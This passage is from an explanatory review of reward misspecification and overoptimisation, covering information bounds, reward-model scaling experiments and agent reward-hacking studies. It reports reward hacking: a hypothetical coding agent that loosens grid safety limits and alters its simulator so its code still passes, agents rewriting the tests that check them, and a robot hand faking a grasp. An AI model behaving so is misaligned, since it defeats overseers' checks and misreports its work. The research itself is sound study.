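In the earlier example with happiness (x) and beauty (y), the weights can be quite wrong before much value is lost. The best state there was worth 6.64. A proxy of 2x + y, which counts happiness double, has its maximum at about (3.74, 2.74), which is worth 6.47, a loss of less than 3 per cent. Beauty disappears entirely only if the proxy gives happiness at least 19 times the weight of beauty. The result is then worth 4.25, the same as if the proxy had left beauty out.

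A model that includes every value can therefore still lead to a bad result, but in this example the weights must be wildly wrong to do as much damage as omitting a value. More generally, very small errors in the weights do little harm when the achievable amounts are limited, because they barely change any option's score and the 2ε bound applies.

### Possible proxies and likely ones

All three results concern what could pass a test. They don't show that training is likely to produce a catastrophic proxy. Cross and colleagues stress this, calling the proxy with the spike "not particularly natural" and saying they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

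To estimate the probability of catastrophe, one would need to know how often training produces each possible proxy. Trained networks seem to favour simple functions, so one could treat simpler proxies as more probable. But a function's simplicity depends on the programming language used to describe it, and the choice of language can make this probability as large or small as one likes. An estimate would need a language that matches the biases of a real training method.

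I think the results are best understood as refuting the argument that a model is safe to maximise because it passed a strict test. The developer also needs a reason to believe that the model's remaining errors aren't among the options it scores highest. The results give no reason to think that they usually are.

### How much a safe objective must convey

Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy make stronger assumptions in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* and conclude that a capable maximiser needs an astronomical amount of information to avoid catastrophe.

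In this model, a designer conveys some information about their preferences, and the agent uses it to build a proxy. The agent then learns how the world works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score. The objective is consequentialist, meaning here that it scores outcomes regardless of how they came about.

They define performance as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen safety threshold between two reference levels, contemporary value and primordial value. Contemporary value is the best an agent can expect to achieve while knowing nothing about the world or about what people want. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. Primordial value is what people can expect when a very capable agent maximises a goal unrelated to their preferences. Such an agent might rearrange the whole world to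 suit its goal, so primordial value is typically far lower than contemporary value.

In one example, a coding agent manages software for an energy grid. It is scored on how few power cuts occur and on whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. An incompetent agent would struggle to get any change accepted, let alone cause a catastrophic blackout.

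The main theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that a proxy must carry about true value to keep performance at or above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) · D(T ‖ P).

Here T is the safety threshold, and P is primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward at that level. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one landing heads with probability T and the other with probability P. A capable agent trying to bring about a given outcome has some probability of succeeding, averaged over all the worlds it might find itself in. The largest such probability for any outcome is p.

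D reflects how much information it takes to pick out an acceptable outcome. It increases slowly as acceptable outcomes become rarer. If T is 0.5, making P a thousand times smaller adds only about 5 bits to D.

The other factor, 1/p, is roughly the number of alternatives the designer has to provide for. The designer fixes the objective before the agent finds out what is possible, so identifying one good outcome isn't enough. If each outcome is possible in only one world in a billion, the designer has to get about a billion fallbacks right.

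A more everyday example shows how the factors multiply. Someone with many allergies leaves instructions for a friend, who will order dinner for them from one of a thousand long menus. Nobody knows yet which menu it will be. One dish in a hundred is safe, and the safe dishes follow no pattern. Picking a safe dish on one menu takes about 6.6 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 100. Knowing what is safe on one menu doesn't help with the others, so instructions need about 6,600 bits to work every time and about 2,300 to work half the time.

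For the coding agent, the paper suggests a figure of terabytes multiplied by millions or billions of outcomes, which is probably too high. It may take terabytes to describe one particular outcome, but D depends on the information needed to find any acceptable outcome, which is 20 bits if one in a million is acceptable. If T is 0.5 and P is also one in a million, D is about 9 bits, and a billion fallbacks would require 9 billion bits, or roughly a gigabyte. People would have to make at least nine billion yes-or-no judgements to provide this much information, because each judgement conveys at most one bit.

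### Do learned models escape the bound?

The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about the others. Human preferences don't fit this assumption, and reward models are useful only because they generalise from the examples people have judged to new ones. For example, if the diner is allergic only to nuts and shellfish, one sentence stating this is enough to work out which of the thousand menus are safe.

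*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* acknowledges this limitation and includes a second theorem that allows some generalisation. Outcomes now fall into known groups, with the same value throughout each group and independent values across groups. The formula is the same, except that p is now the chance of reaching a group instead of a single outcome. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue that this needn't reduce the requirement much, because similar outcomes tend to be possible in the same worlds. If all the outcomes in a group are always possible in the same worlds, reaching the group is exactly as hard as reaching any particular outcome in it.

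I find this unconvincing. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each possible in one world in a million. If all of them are possible in the same worlds, the designer still needs about a million fallbacks. But if each is possible independently of the others, the agent can reach at least one of them in 63 per cent of worlds, and 1/p falls from a million to about 1.6. Many things people want are broad in this way. There are countless ways to keep the lights on, and a capable agent could find one in almost any world.

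But a lower minimum doesn't prove that a modest amount of information is enough. The agent still has to learn the right groups, and its generalisations have to hold for the unusual outcomes that a maximiser looks for. Grace argues that learned models make less damaging errors than written lists. In a discussion of *But exactly how complex and fragile*, she adds that imperfect alignment would be a big problem if an AI suddenly took over the world, but would not obviously destroy all value. She may be right about most learned models, but the spike construction shows that a model can generalise well nearly everywhere and still be wrong at its maximum.

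The result also depends on the model's assumption that the designer has to convey everything before the agent learns about the world. If the friend can phone the diner after seeing the menu, 6.6 bits are enough even when the allergies follow no pattern. The paper recommends research on this kind of continual learning, in which people correct the agent as they watch it act and the agent asks about outcomes it is unsure of. It also notes that companies often deploy systems whose parameters no longer change, and that such systems aren't explicitly maximising anything. The theorem doesn't settle whether they behave as if they were.

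### Catastrophic compared with what?

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) replace their earlier definition of catastrophe, which they call problematic because it relies on an assumption about what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve.

Marklund and colleagues also object to the standard that Cross and colleagues use. It defines a full catastrophe as the worst possible state, which a malicious agent would aim for, but most people who worry about misaligned AI have an indifferent agent in mind. Marklund and colleagues compare an indifferent agent to people who cut down a rainforest for their own purposes, which is terrible for the animals but arguably much better for them than deliberate torture. A partial catastrophe only requires true value to end up at or below some chosen level, which isn't tied to any reference point. In the example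 with happiness and beauty, a proxy that leads from (2, 2), worth 4, to a state worth 4.25 would count as partially catastrophic at the level 4.25, even though people end up better off.

The new definition measures the degree of catastrophe by how far performance falls from baseline value towards orthogonal value. Baseline value is what people can expect if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value is the expected value of a course of events that an extremely short computer program could generate without any information about what people want. In the building game *Minecraft*, such a program might replace everything, including a city that players had built, with random blocks or with air.

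Baseline value includes the progress people would have made by themselves, and this can make a large difference. In one worked example, a small grid on which human activity gradually improves the state, baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the present state and 3.7 from expected improvements. Orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that froze everything as it is now would be 47 per cent of the way to catastrophe. The paper doesn't derive a new information bound from this definition, so the old bound still depends on the abandoned one.

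### A little pressure with a poor proxy

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* also proves Goldilocks' Law, which is that some proxy, however little information it carries, improves on contemporary value if it is optimised lightly enough. The agent starts with the policies that look best before it knows anything and shifts probability towards those with higher proxy scores, while a KL penalty limits this shift. The theorem assumes finite numbers of policies and outcomes, and a nonzero chance that the starting policies differ in true value.

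The proof constructs a proxy by multiplying true reward by a small number η and adding random noise. A smaller η makes the proxy less informative. At the start, average true value rises at a rate of η times the variance of true value among the starting policies. This follows from the covariance rule for the first small step, because noise unrelated to true value has no covariance with it on average. The guarantee depends on choosing noise that is unrelated to true value.

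The gain may also be tiny. Suppose an agent has 1,000 policies that it can't tell apart before it learns about the world. Of these, 900 leave things as they are, which is worth 1, and each of the other 100 leads to a different disaster, worth 0. Choosing at random therefore has an expected value of 0.9. The proxy's score for each of the 101 outcomes is a tenth of its true value plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1.

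If the agent maximises this score, the status quo has hardly any advantage over the 100 rivals it must outscore, and average true value falls to about 0.01. Very light reweighting helps slightly. At the best level of pressure, a β of about 0.055, it raises average true value from 0.9 to about 0.90025, and the gain disappears by a β of about 0.11.

The earlier result that selection can't lower average value when error is independent of value doesn't apply here, because it required good and bad options to have the same spread of errors. In this example each outcome has its own error, so the 900 good policies share a single error, while the bad ones have 100 different errors between them. The largest error is therefore nearly always on a disaster. The same could happen wherever there are few ways for things to go well and many for them to go badly, and a proxy with unbiased noise would then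 be safe only under very light pressure.

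## Experiments that optimise language models against a learned score

The examples so far have mostly used invented numbers. To find out how real learned scores behave, researchers optimise a language model against one and check whether its answers improve. Checking is expensive because detecting small changes in quality at many levels of optimisation pressure takes a great many human judgements.

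Gao and colleagues avoided this cost in 2022 by letting a larger reward model stand in for people. Later researchers have used the same steps with variations:

1. A large reward model, the gold model, scores pairs of answers and marks the better one in each pair.
2. A smaller reward model, the proxy, learns to predict these labels.
3. Best-of-n or reinforcement learning optimises a language model against the proxy alone.
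4. At each level of pressure, the researchers score the resulting answers with the gold model.

Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. In the main experiments, each proxy learned from 90,000 comparisons, and the language model was a version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters. They set the gold scale so that the original model's answers averaged 0, with a standard deviation of 1.

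One test question was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? These are some of the answers that best-of-n chose using a proxy with 12 million parameters.

| Draws | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
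| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With ten draws, the answer with the highest learned score was right, but with a hundred draws it was wrong. As the number of draws grows, the gold score for a single question varies erratically, but the average over many questions rises smoothly and then falls.

### Where the gold reward peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the average gold reward well:

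best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The researchers estimated the constants α and β from the results. This β is unrelated to the earlier β, which measured the strength of reweighting. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 draws (about 10 nats).

The covariance rule for the first small step helps explain the square root. Under light exponential reweighting, true value rises in proportion to the strength of the reweighting and KL divergence rises with the square of that strength, so the gain is proportional to d, the square root of the KL divergence. Early gains therefore require very little KL divergence. If the proxy and the gold score have a correlation of 0.5, for example, the first 0.01 nats add about 0.07 standard deviations of gold reward.

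For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where the KL divergence is α²/(4β²) and the gold reward is α²/(4β). The curve is a parabola in d, so the reward returns to its starting level when d is twice as large and the KL four times as large. Suppose the peak is at 4 nats, or about 150 draws. The gold reward would then return to its starting level at 16 nats, which takes about 24 million draws. If the formula holds that far out, best-of-n would have to go far past the peak before its answers became worse than unselected ones.

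For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, which is zero at d = e^(α/β − 1). The gold reward peaks there at β · e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level when d is e times as large, which is about 7.4 times the KL. The formula gives an infinite slope at d = 0, and Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds there, so it is a poor guide to the smallest amounts of reinforcement learning, which matter most for the claim about marginal optimisation.

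### How a better proxy moves the peak

Larger proxies could be optimised further before the gold reward peaked. For reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every size of proxy, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The position of the peak depends exponentially on α/β, so a modest fall in β can move it much further out. If β fell from α/2 to α/3, the peak would move from 7.4 nats to about 55, and the gold reward there would be about 80 per cent higher.

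More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. On a measure of prediction error where guessing scores 0.693, proxies trained on 2,000 comparisons scored 0.686. Training on the same 2,000 four times lowered the error only to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

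The size of the language model mattered much less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. This suggests that the quality of the score, rather than the size of the model, determined how far the score could be optimised before the gold reward fell, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Penalising KL had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping the training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

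They also calculated what might happen if developers collected new judgements along the way. Suppose the developers divide a distance d into k equal stages and train a new proxy at the start of each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward is

k · (d/k) · (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

The peak is then k times as far out in d. This resembles Popper's advice to reform in steps and learn from each one, but the researchers did not test it, and the formula must fail when the stages become very short.

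### How much pressure the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one and tested part of it. They consider a language model that can use M comparisons and whose KL divergence from the original may not exceed K. In their theory, the gold rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that

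gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The KL budget sets the first limit. Raising the mean of a normal distribution by g standard deviations takes at least g²/2 nats of KL divergence, so K nats can raise it by at most √(2K) standard deviations.

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a new prompt. The comparisons give no information about the remaining answers, so choosing among those gains nothing on average. The best of N draws from a bell curve is on average at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. Setting N to 2pM gives roughly the second limit. Aouad and colleagues also construct a method that gets within a constant factor of the combined limit, even when some labels are wrong.

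The two limits meet when K is about ln(2pM). Developers who apply less pressure than this forgo gains that the data could support, but the data can't support any further gain beyond this point.

The theorem implies that the gold reward plateaus at that point rather than falling. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of each answer's gold reward given the comparisons, and maximising such an estimate never lowers the expected gold reward. For the gold reward to fall, the proxy must rate some answers higher than the evidence justifies, as trained networks evidently do.

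To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers to real users' prompts. Then they applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, they compared four ways this peak could grow with M.

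| Peak gain grows in line with | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 99.2% |
| ln M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

The last two are clearly wrong, but the first two are hard to tell apart. If both curves are matched at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ by at most about 4 per cent of the total rise. For the two larger proxies, √(ln M) fitted significantly better when the labels were noise-free. When the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels, ln M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. Exponential reweighting gave much the same results as best-of-n.

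The larger datasets also had more prompts and allowed more training steps. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons and each step used 600, so the smallest dataset provided one step on two prompts, and the largest provided 500 steps on a thousand. The extra steps were probably not the main cause of the improvement, given the earlier finding that repeating the same data hardly helps. But the new prompts may have mattered more than the number of comparisons.

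The KL divergence of best-of-n is close to ln n − 1, so a KL budget that grows like ln M allows n to grow in proportion to M. Ten times as many comparisons would justify searching ten times as many options. The benefit is small, however, because √(ln M) rises by only about a tenth between 30,000 and 300,000 comparisons.

The data needed grows much faster than the optimisation pressure. If p is close to 1, 20 nats requires several hundred million comparisons, and 30 nats requires several trillion. An optimiser that searches for the best outcome it can reach may apply far more than 30 nats. The independence assumption probably makes these figures too pessimistic for values that generalise well, as it did in the theory of Marklund and colleagues.

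The budget is still a prediction, because the experiment measured how high the gold reward rose but didn't fit a formula to where it peaked. Drawing 8,192 answers corresponds to at most 8 nats, while ln 300,000 is 12.6. Unless p is small, the predicted peak for the largest datasets is beyond the range the researchers tested.

### Curves that don't rise and then fall

Optimising an imperfect proxy need not produce a peak in quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers perfectly, so selection never does harm. The paper also describes a production system in which an automated rewrite of a prompt raised the share of explanations passing an automated judge from 23 to 80 per cent. The new prompt had merely adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly, and the system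 became no more precise at identifying defects.

To see which of the four shapes in their theorem occur in practice, Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. In half the datasets, they gave a quarter of the comparisons the wrong label. They then applied best-of-n to 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each.

With many of the proxies, the gold reward showed the familiar rise and fall, especially when some labels were wrong. With others, it fell as soon as selection began. With a few, it fell or stayed level over small and moderate numbers of draws and then rose. The rise before the fall was clearer with less training data. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that the errors of a proxy trained on more data may appear sooner, but they did not test this. The result is hard to reconcile with the other experiments, in which more data helped, and such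 small proxies may not be a good guide to larger ones.

The immediate declines are counterexamples to the claim that light optimisation of a learned score is safe, but a modest number of trusted judgements would reveal the problem before anyone used the proxy. Taking the better-scoring of two answers changes the average gold reward by exactly twice its covariance with the proxy's ranking. So if light selection does harm, the proxy must already be ranking ordinary answers to the same prompt in the wrong direction on average. The same judgements could easily miss the cause of a late fall.

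### Training without a separate reward model

Some training methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). The language model still contains an implicit score for each answer, proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed that answer's probability.

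These methods overoptimise too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. In place of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to one written by a person. As they allowed more KL divergence, this win rate generally rose and then fell. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, though a simple quadratic in d fitted them about as well.

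Models that were allowed to diverge a lot did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse, so even a single pass through the data was not light optimisation. The smallest model overoptimised almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer summaries did not remove the problem.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline partly to training data that doesn't determine a single best model. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contains one judgement that the first is better than the second and one that the second is better than the first. Any model that makes the first two equally likely minimises DPO's loss. This includes a model that gives each of them half the probability, but also one that gives all the probability to the third answer, which nobody has judged. In a small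 simulated task, all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences absent from the data.

### Accurate judges that train worse writers

Developers often judge a reward model by how accurately it predicts preferences on a fixed set of test pairs. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, investigated whether this accuracy predicts what happens when a language model is optimised against the reward model. Their generative reward models are language models that compare two texts and write a verdict. Some give the verdict immediately, and others reason first.

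The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model, the gold judge, on Reddit votes to choose the better of two stories. It agreed with the votes on 79 per cent of test pairs. They then trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on the gold judge's choices. They used each smaller judge to train a separate language model, the writer, which repeatedly generated pairs of new stories and was updated on the judge's choices. The gold judge also compared the stories of different writers, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings like those in chess.

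The judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate at every size on ordinary pairs of human-written stories. Yet training against the judges that answered immediately produced the better writer in seven of eight matched settings. These writers' peak ratings were 126 points higher on average, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about two in three comparisons. The difference was within the margin of error in three of the eight settings. The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so reasoning may not explain the difference.

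Even among judges of the same kind, accuracy did not reliably predict which judge would produce the better writer. The researchers saved copies of one reasoning judge during its training. Training a writer with a copy that was 79.2 per cent accurate gave better results than using a later copy that was 82.3 per cent accurate.

Which judge was better could also depend on how long the writer trained. In one comparison, a writer trained against a fully trained reasoning judge reached a rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. The same judge before any special training was right only about 60 per cent of the time. Its writer never reached such a high peak, but it was rated 542 at step 460. The more accurate judge was therefore the better choice only for a developer who planned to stop early.

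More capable writers seemed to start getting worse sooner. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest writers were still near their best at the end of training, while the 4-billion-parameter writer peaked at about step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter writer at about step 130. Gao and colleagues found no such effect of size, but they measured when the peak came by KL distance rather than training steps, and a larger model may simply cover the same distance in fewer steps.

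Raychev and colleagues used a judge that answered immediately and varied the strength of the penalty that keeps the writer close to its original behaviour. Reducing the penalty from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the writer's peak rating from 357 to 1,122. All the settings they tried were apparently on the rising part of the curve, where a stronger penalty mainly prevented improvement.

The ranking of the two kinds of judge is less certain than it appears from these numbers. The gold judge answers immediately and comes from the same family of models, so it may favour the same kinds of story as the other immediate judges. When the researchers asked a different and much larger model to compare stories from two of the settings, it preferred those by writers trained with immediate judges in only 42 of 80 cases.

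### The gold score is also a model

Every gold score in these experiments came from a model, so the experiments measure the gap between a proxy and another learned score and miss any error that the two share. In the riddle about holes and water, for example, the gold model scored the pothole above the sponge. A researcher who trusted the gold score would conclude that 30,000 draws had produced a better answer than ten.

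The stories show the same problem. Raychev and colleagues found that in one setting, 94 per cent of the stories by the best writer trained by an immediate judge began with the same line. The gold judge compared two stories at a time, so it could not penalise the repetition. Both the gold score and the proxy omitted variety, so a reader of the whole collection might have noticed a decline while the measured quality was still rising.

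Human labels would remove only some of these errors. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. People really did prefer what they saw, so a model that predicted their judgements perfectly would still have rewarded the false grasp.

The measured harm is also mild. At worst, these models produced poor answers, summaries or stories, which a reader can throw away. The curves show averages, which rare disasters barely change. If one answer in a million had a gold score 1,000 standard deviations below the mean, the average would fall by only 0.001 standard deviations. The models could only write text for a judge to score, so they could not tamper with the scoring or change anything else in the world.

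## Experiments with agents that act over many steps

An agent that acts over many steps changes its own situation as it goes, so a series of ordinary-looking actions can take it into situations that nobody considered when they wrote or trained the proxy. It may also be able to interfere with whatever produces its score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classifies exploits by what they target. At the lowest level, a model exploits surface features, for example by writing longer answers. At the highest, an agent changes its surroundings, for example by rewriting the tests that check its work.

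In the older experiments, researchers trained small networks from scratch in simulators, where they could define true value exactly. The more recent ones use language models, which have learned a good deal about what people want before any scoring begins.

### Sudden drops in simulated tasks

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied how an agent's capability affects what happens when it optimises a faulty proxy. They wrote nine proxies for four simulated tasks: driving cars through traffic, setting Covid restrictions for a city, giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and playing the Atari game *Riverraid*. Some proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights, some replaced a goal with something related, and one measured traffic only near a junction.

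The researchers mainly varied the size of the agent's network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. As the networks grew, true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, suddenly in four of those cases.

In one traffic task, a car joins a busy motorway from a slip road. The true goal includes a short average journey time, and the proxy replaces this with a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly, while agents with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. Stopping can score better on the proxy. For example, if merging would slow all twenty cars to 28 metres per second, stopping one car while the other nineteen travel at 30 gives a higher average speed of 28.5, even though the stopped car never finishes its journey.

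This example also suggests why the drop was sudden. A car either joins the motorway or doesn't, so there is little room for a gradual change between the two strategies. Each network size was a separate training run, so the drop is a difference between agents, not a change in one agent during training.

Pan and colleagues also varied capability in ways other than network size. With more training on *Riverraid*, true reward rose and then fell under a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. That proxy had done no harm as the networks grew, so the count of five harmful proxies depends on which kind of capability one varies. Giving the traffic agent finer control of its acceleration lowered true reward but left the proxy roughly level, so a developer who watched only the proxy would have missed the decline. Giving the Covid agent better information through more testing had a similar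 but smaller effect.

Some of the harm depends on what counts as true reward. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment, including emergency visits. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. At the paper's prices of $1,350 per visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin, preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks' treatment cost more overall, but many patients would still prefer it.

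Checking the correlation between proxy and true reward would not have given much warning. Pan and colleagues measured it over 30 runs, once early in training and once when the proxy reward was highest. The correlation was usually lower at the later point, but still strongly positive in most cases where true reward had fallen. The exception was the proxy that replaced journey time with speed, where the correlation was negative.

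The researchers also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. They measured how often a detector rated a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one, which would happen 50 per cent of the time by guessing. One detector scored 89 per cent on a traffic task but only 45 per cent on the Covid task.

### Why true reward can turn downwards

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the turn with geometry. They describe an agent by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. This list of frequencies, called the agent's occupancy measure, can be treated as a point in space. The agent's total reward is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that action in that state. Every reward function therefore has a direction in which reward rises fastest,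 like the uphill direction on a tilted plane.

The points an agent can reach form a solid with flat faces. Training moves the agent roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Inside the solid, this also raises true reward as long as that direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that raises true reward fastest. When the agent reaches a face, it can only move along that face. The proxy keeps rising, but true reward may fall. In the earlier example with happiness and beauty, the agent reached such a boundary when it ran out of spare budget.

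Suppose the proxy's direction and the true direction are 30 degrees apart on a flat surface. Until the agent reaches a wall, each unit of distance adds 1 to the proxy and 0.87 to true reward. What happens then depends on the wall's angle and on which side of the proxy's direction the true direction lies.

| Angle between the proxy's direction and a line straight into the wall | Proxy gain per unit along the wall | True gain, less favourable side | True gain, more favourable side |
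|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 0.34 | −0.17 | 0.77 |
| 40° | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.94 |

In this example, true reward falls only if the angle between the proxy and true directions is larger than the angle in the first column. True reward is therefore more likely to fall when the proxy is less accurate or when the agent meets a wall nearly head-on. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along the steepest path, and conclude that true reward becomes more likely to fall as optimisation continues.

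To find out how often true reward falls, the researchers ran experiments in small artificial worlds: grids, branching trees and random networks of up to 512 states. For each world, they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as true, and blended it with the other in different proportions to make ten proxies. True reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3 per cent of the experiments.

This figure includes tiny falls and falls that still left the agent better off than when it started. It also depends on the mix of proxies, which ranged from nearly perfect to almost unrelated to true reward, so it doesn't estimate how often proxies written by people fail. The patterns are more informative. When the proxy was closer to true reward, falls were smaller and often came later. Falls were also smaller for agents that gave less weight to the distant future. The number of states made no significant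 difference.

### Stopping before true reward falls

If developers know that the angle between the proxy and true directions is at most θ, the geometry implies that they should stop as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its rate in the steepest direction. In the example, sin 30° is 0.5, so they would stop at the first wall, where the gain is 0.34, but continue along the second, where it is 0.64.

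The rule guarantees that true reward has not fallen by that point, whichever reward function within the angle is the true one. In the table, stopping at the first wall prevents a loss of 0.17 per unit if the true direction lies on the less favourable side, but gives up a gain of 0.77 if it lies on the other.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it also gave up a lot of true reward. The average loss ranged from about 10 per cent in the random networks to 44 per cent on grids where the agent could slip over a cliff. Losses were very uneven, and half of the runs in the random networks lost almost nothing. Among runs in which true reward would otherwise have fallen, the break-even point on a fitted line was a fall of about a fifth of the full range of true reward. For smaller falls, stopping early usually lost more true reward than it saved, though individual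 runs varied widely around the line.

The guarantee can also fail if developers assume too small an angle, and the result can then be as bad as optimising without the rule. To estimate the angle, developers need some trusted judgements of true value. Karwowski and colleagues suggest gathering more of these judgements whenever the agent reaches the stopping point, improving the proxy, and then continuing to optimise. They prove that this procedure reaches the best policy if the developers' information keeps improving until no error remains.

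### Penalising actions or the states they lead to

Karwowski and colleagues count any fall in true reward from its peak as a failure. *Correlated Proxies* instead compares the result with a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving such as typical human driving. A proxy must correlate with true reward in the states and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking happens when an agent optimises that proxy and ends up with less true reward than the base policy. This definition excludes proxies that never had that correlation, and mediocre results that are no worse than the base policy's.

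The researchers tested it on the traffic, Covid and insulin simulators, on a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes, and on a language model. In every case the proxy correlated with true reward under the base policy, and optimising the proxy without restraint gave worse results than the base policy. For the insulin task, they reversed the roles Pan and colleagues had chosen, making the patient's health the true goal and using a proxy that put too much emphasis on the cost of insulin.

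Their lower bound on the gain in true reward limits how far the agent's states and actions together may move from those of the base policy. The usual KL penalty for language models compares only the choice of action in each state. For single answers the two are equivalent, but over many steps they can differ greatly.

If optimisation raises an agent's probability of stepping right rather than left from 50% to 60%, the divergence at each step is only 0.02 nats, about a tenth of that from picking the better of two samples. But after 1,000 steps the agent will on average be 200 places to the right of where it started. Without optimisation, it would get that far less than once in a billion attempts.

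Similarly, an agent in the insulin simulator tended to give only slightly less insulin than the base policy, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. *Correlated Proxies* proves that almost all penalties based on actions alone fail to guarantee a minimum level of true reward.

The table compares the two kinds of penalty, using chi-squared divergence for both. Higher scores are better, and the traffic and insulin scores are in thousands.

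| Task | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Covid | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In the insulin task, penalising both states and actions achieved 86 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward, while penalising actions alone achieved none. In the Covid task, even the better penalty achieved 11 per cent. A faulty proxy can therefore be useful with the right penalty, but how useful varies a great deal.

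These figures are also favourable because the researchers chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward, which developers usually can't see. Penalising states is also harder in practice, because it requires a second network that learns to distinguish the agent's states from the base policy's.

### Language models that should keep a balance

Some goals involve keeping a quantity, such as body temperature, within a range rather than raising it. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave goals of this kind to two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model attempted each task ten times, with 100 steps per attempt. After every step, the model received its rewards and penalties as separate numbers.

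In one task, the model had to keep a single quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. Both models mostly succeeded, but they did much worse with two independent quantities, each with a target of 100. In one run, GPT-4o mini behaved sensibly for about 40 steps, then kept adding to a quantity that was already too high and finished 227 above the target. In another run, it increased the amount it added by five units at a time, with a few interruptions, and finished 10,978 above the target.

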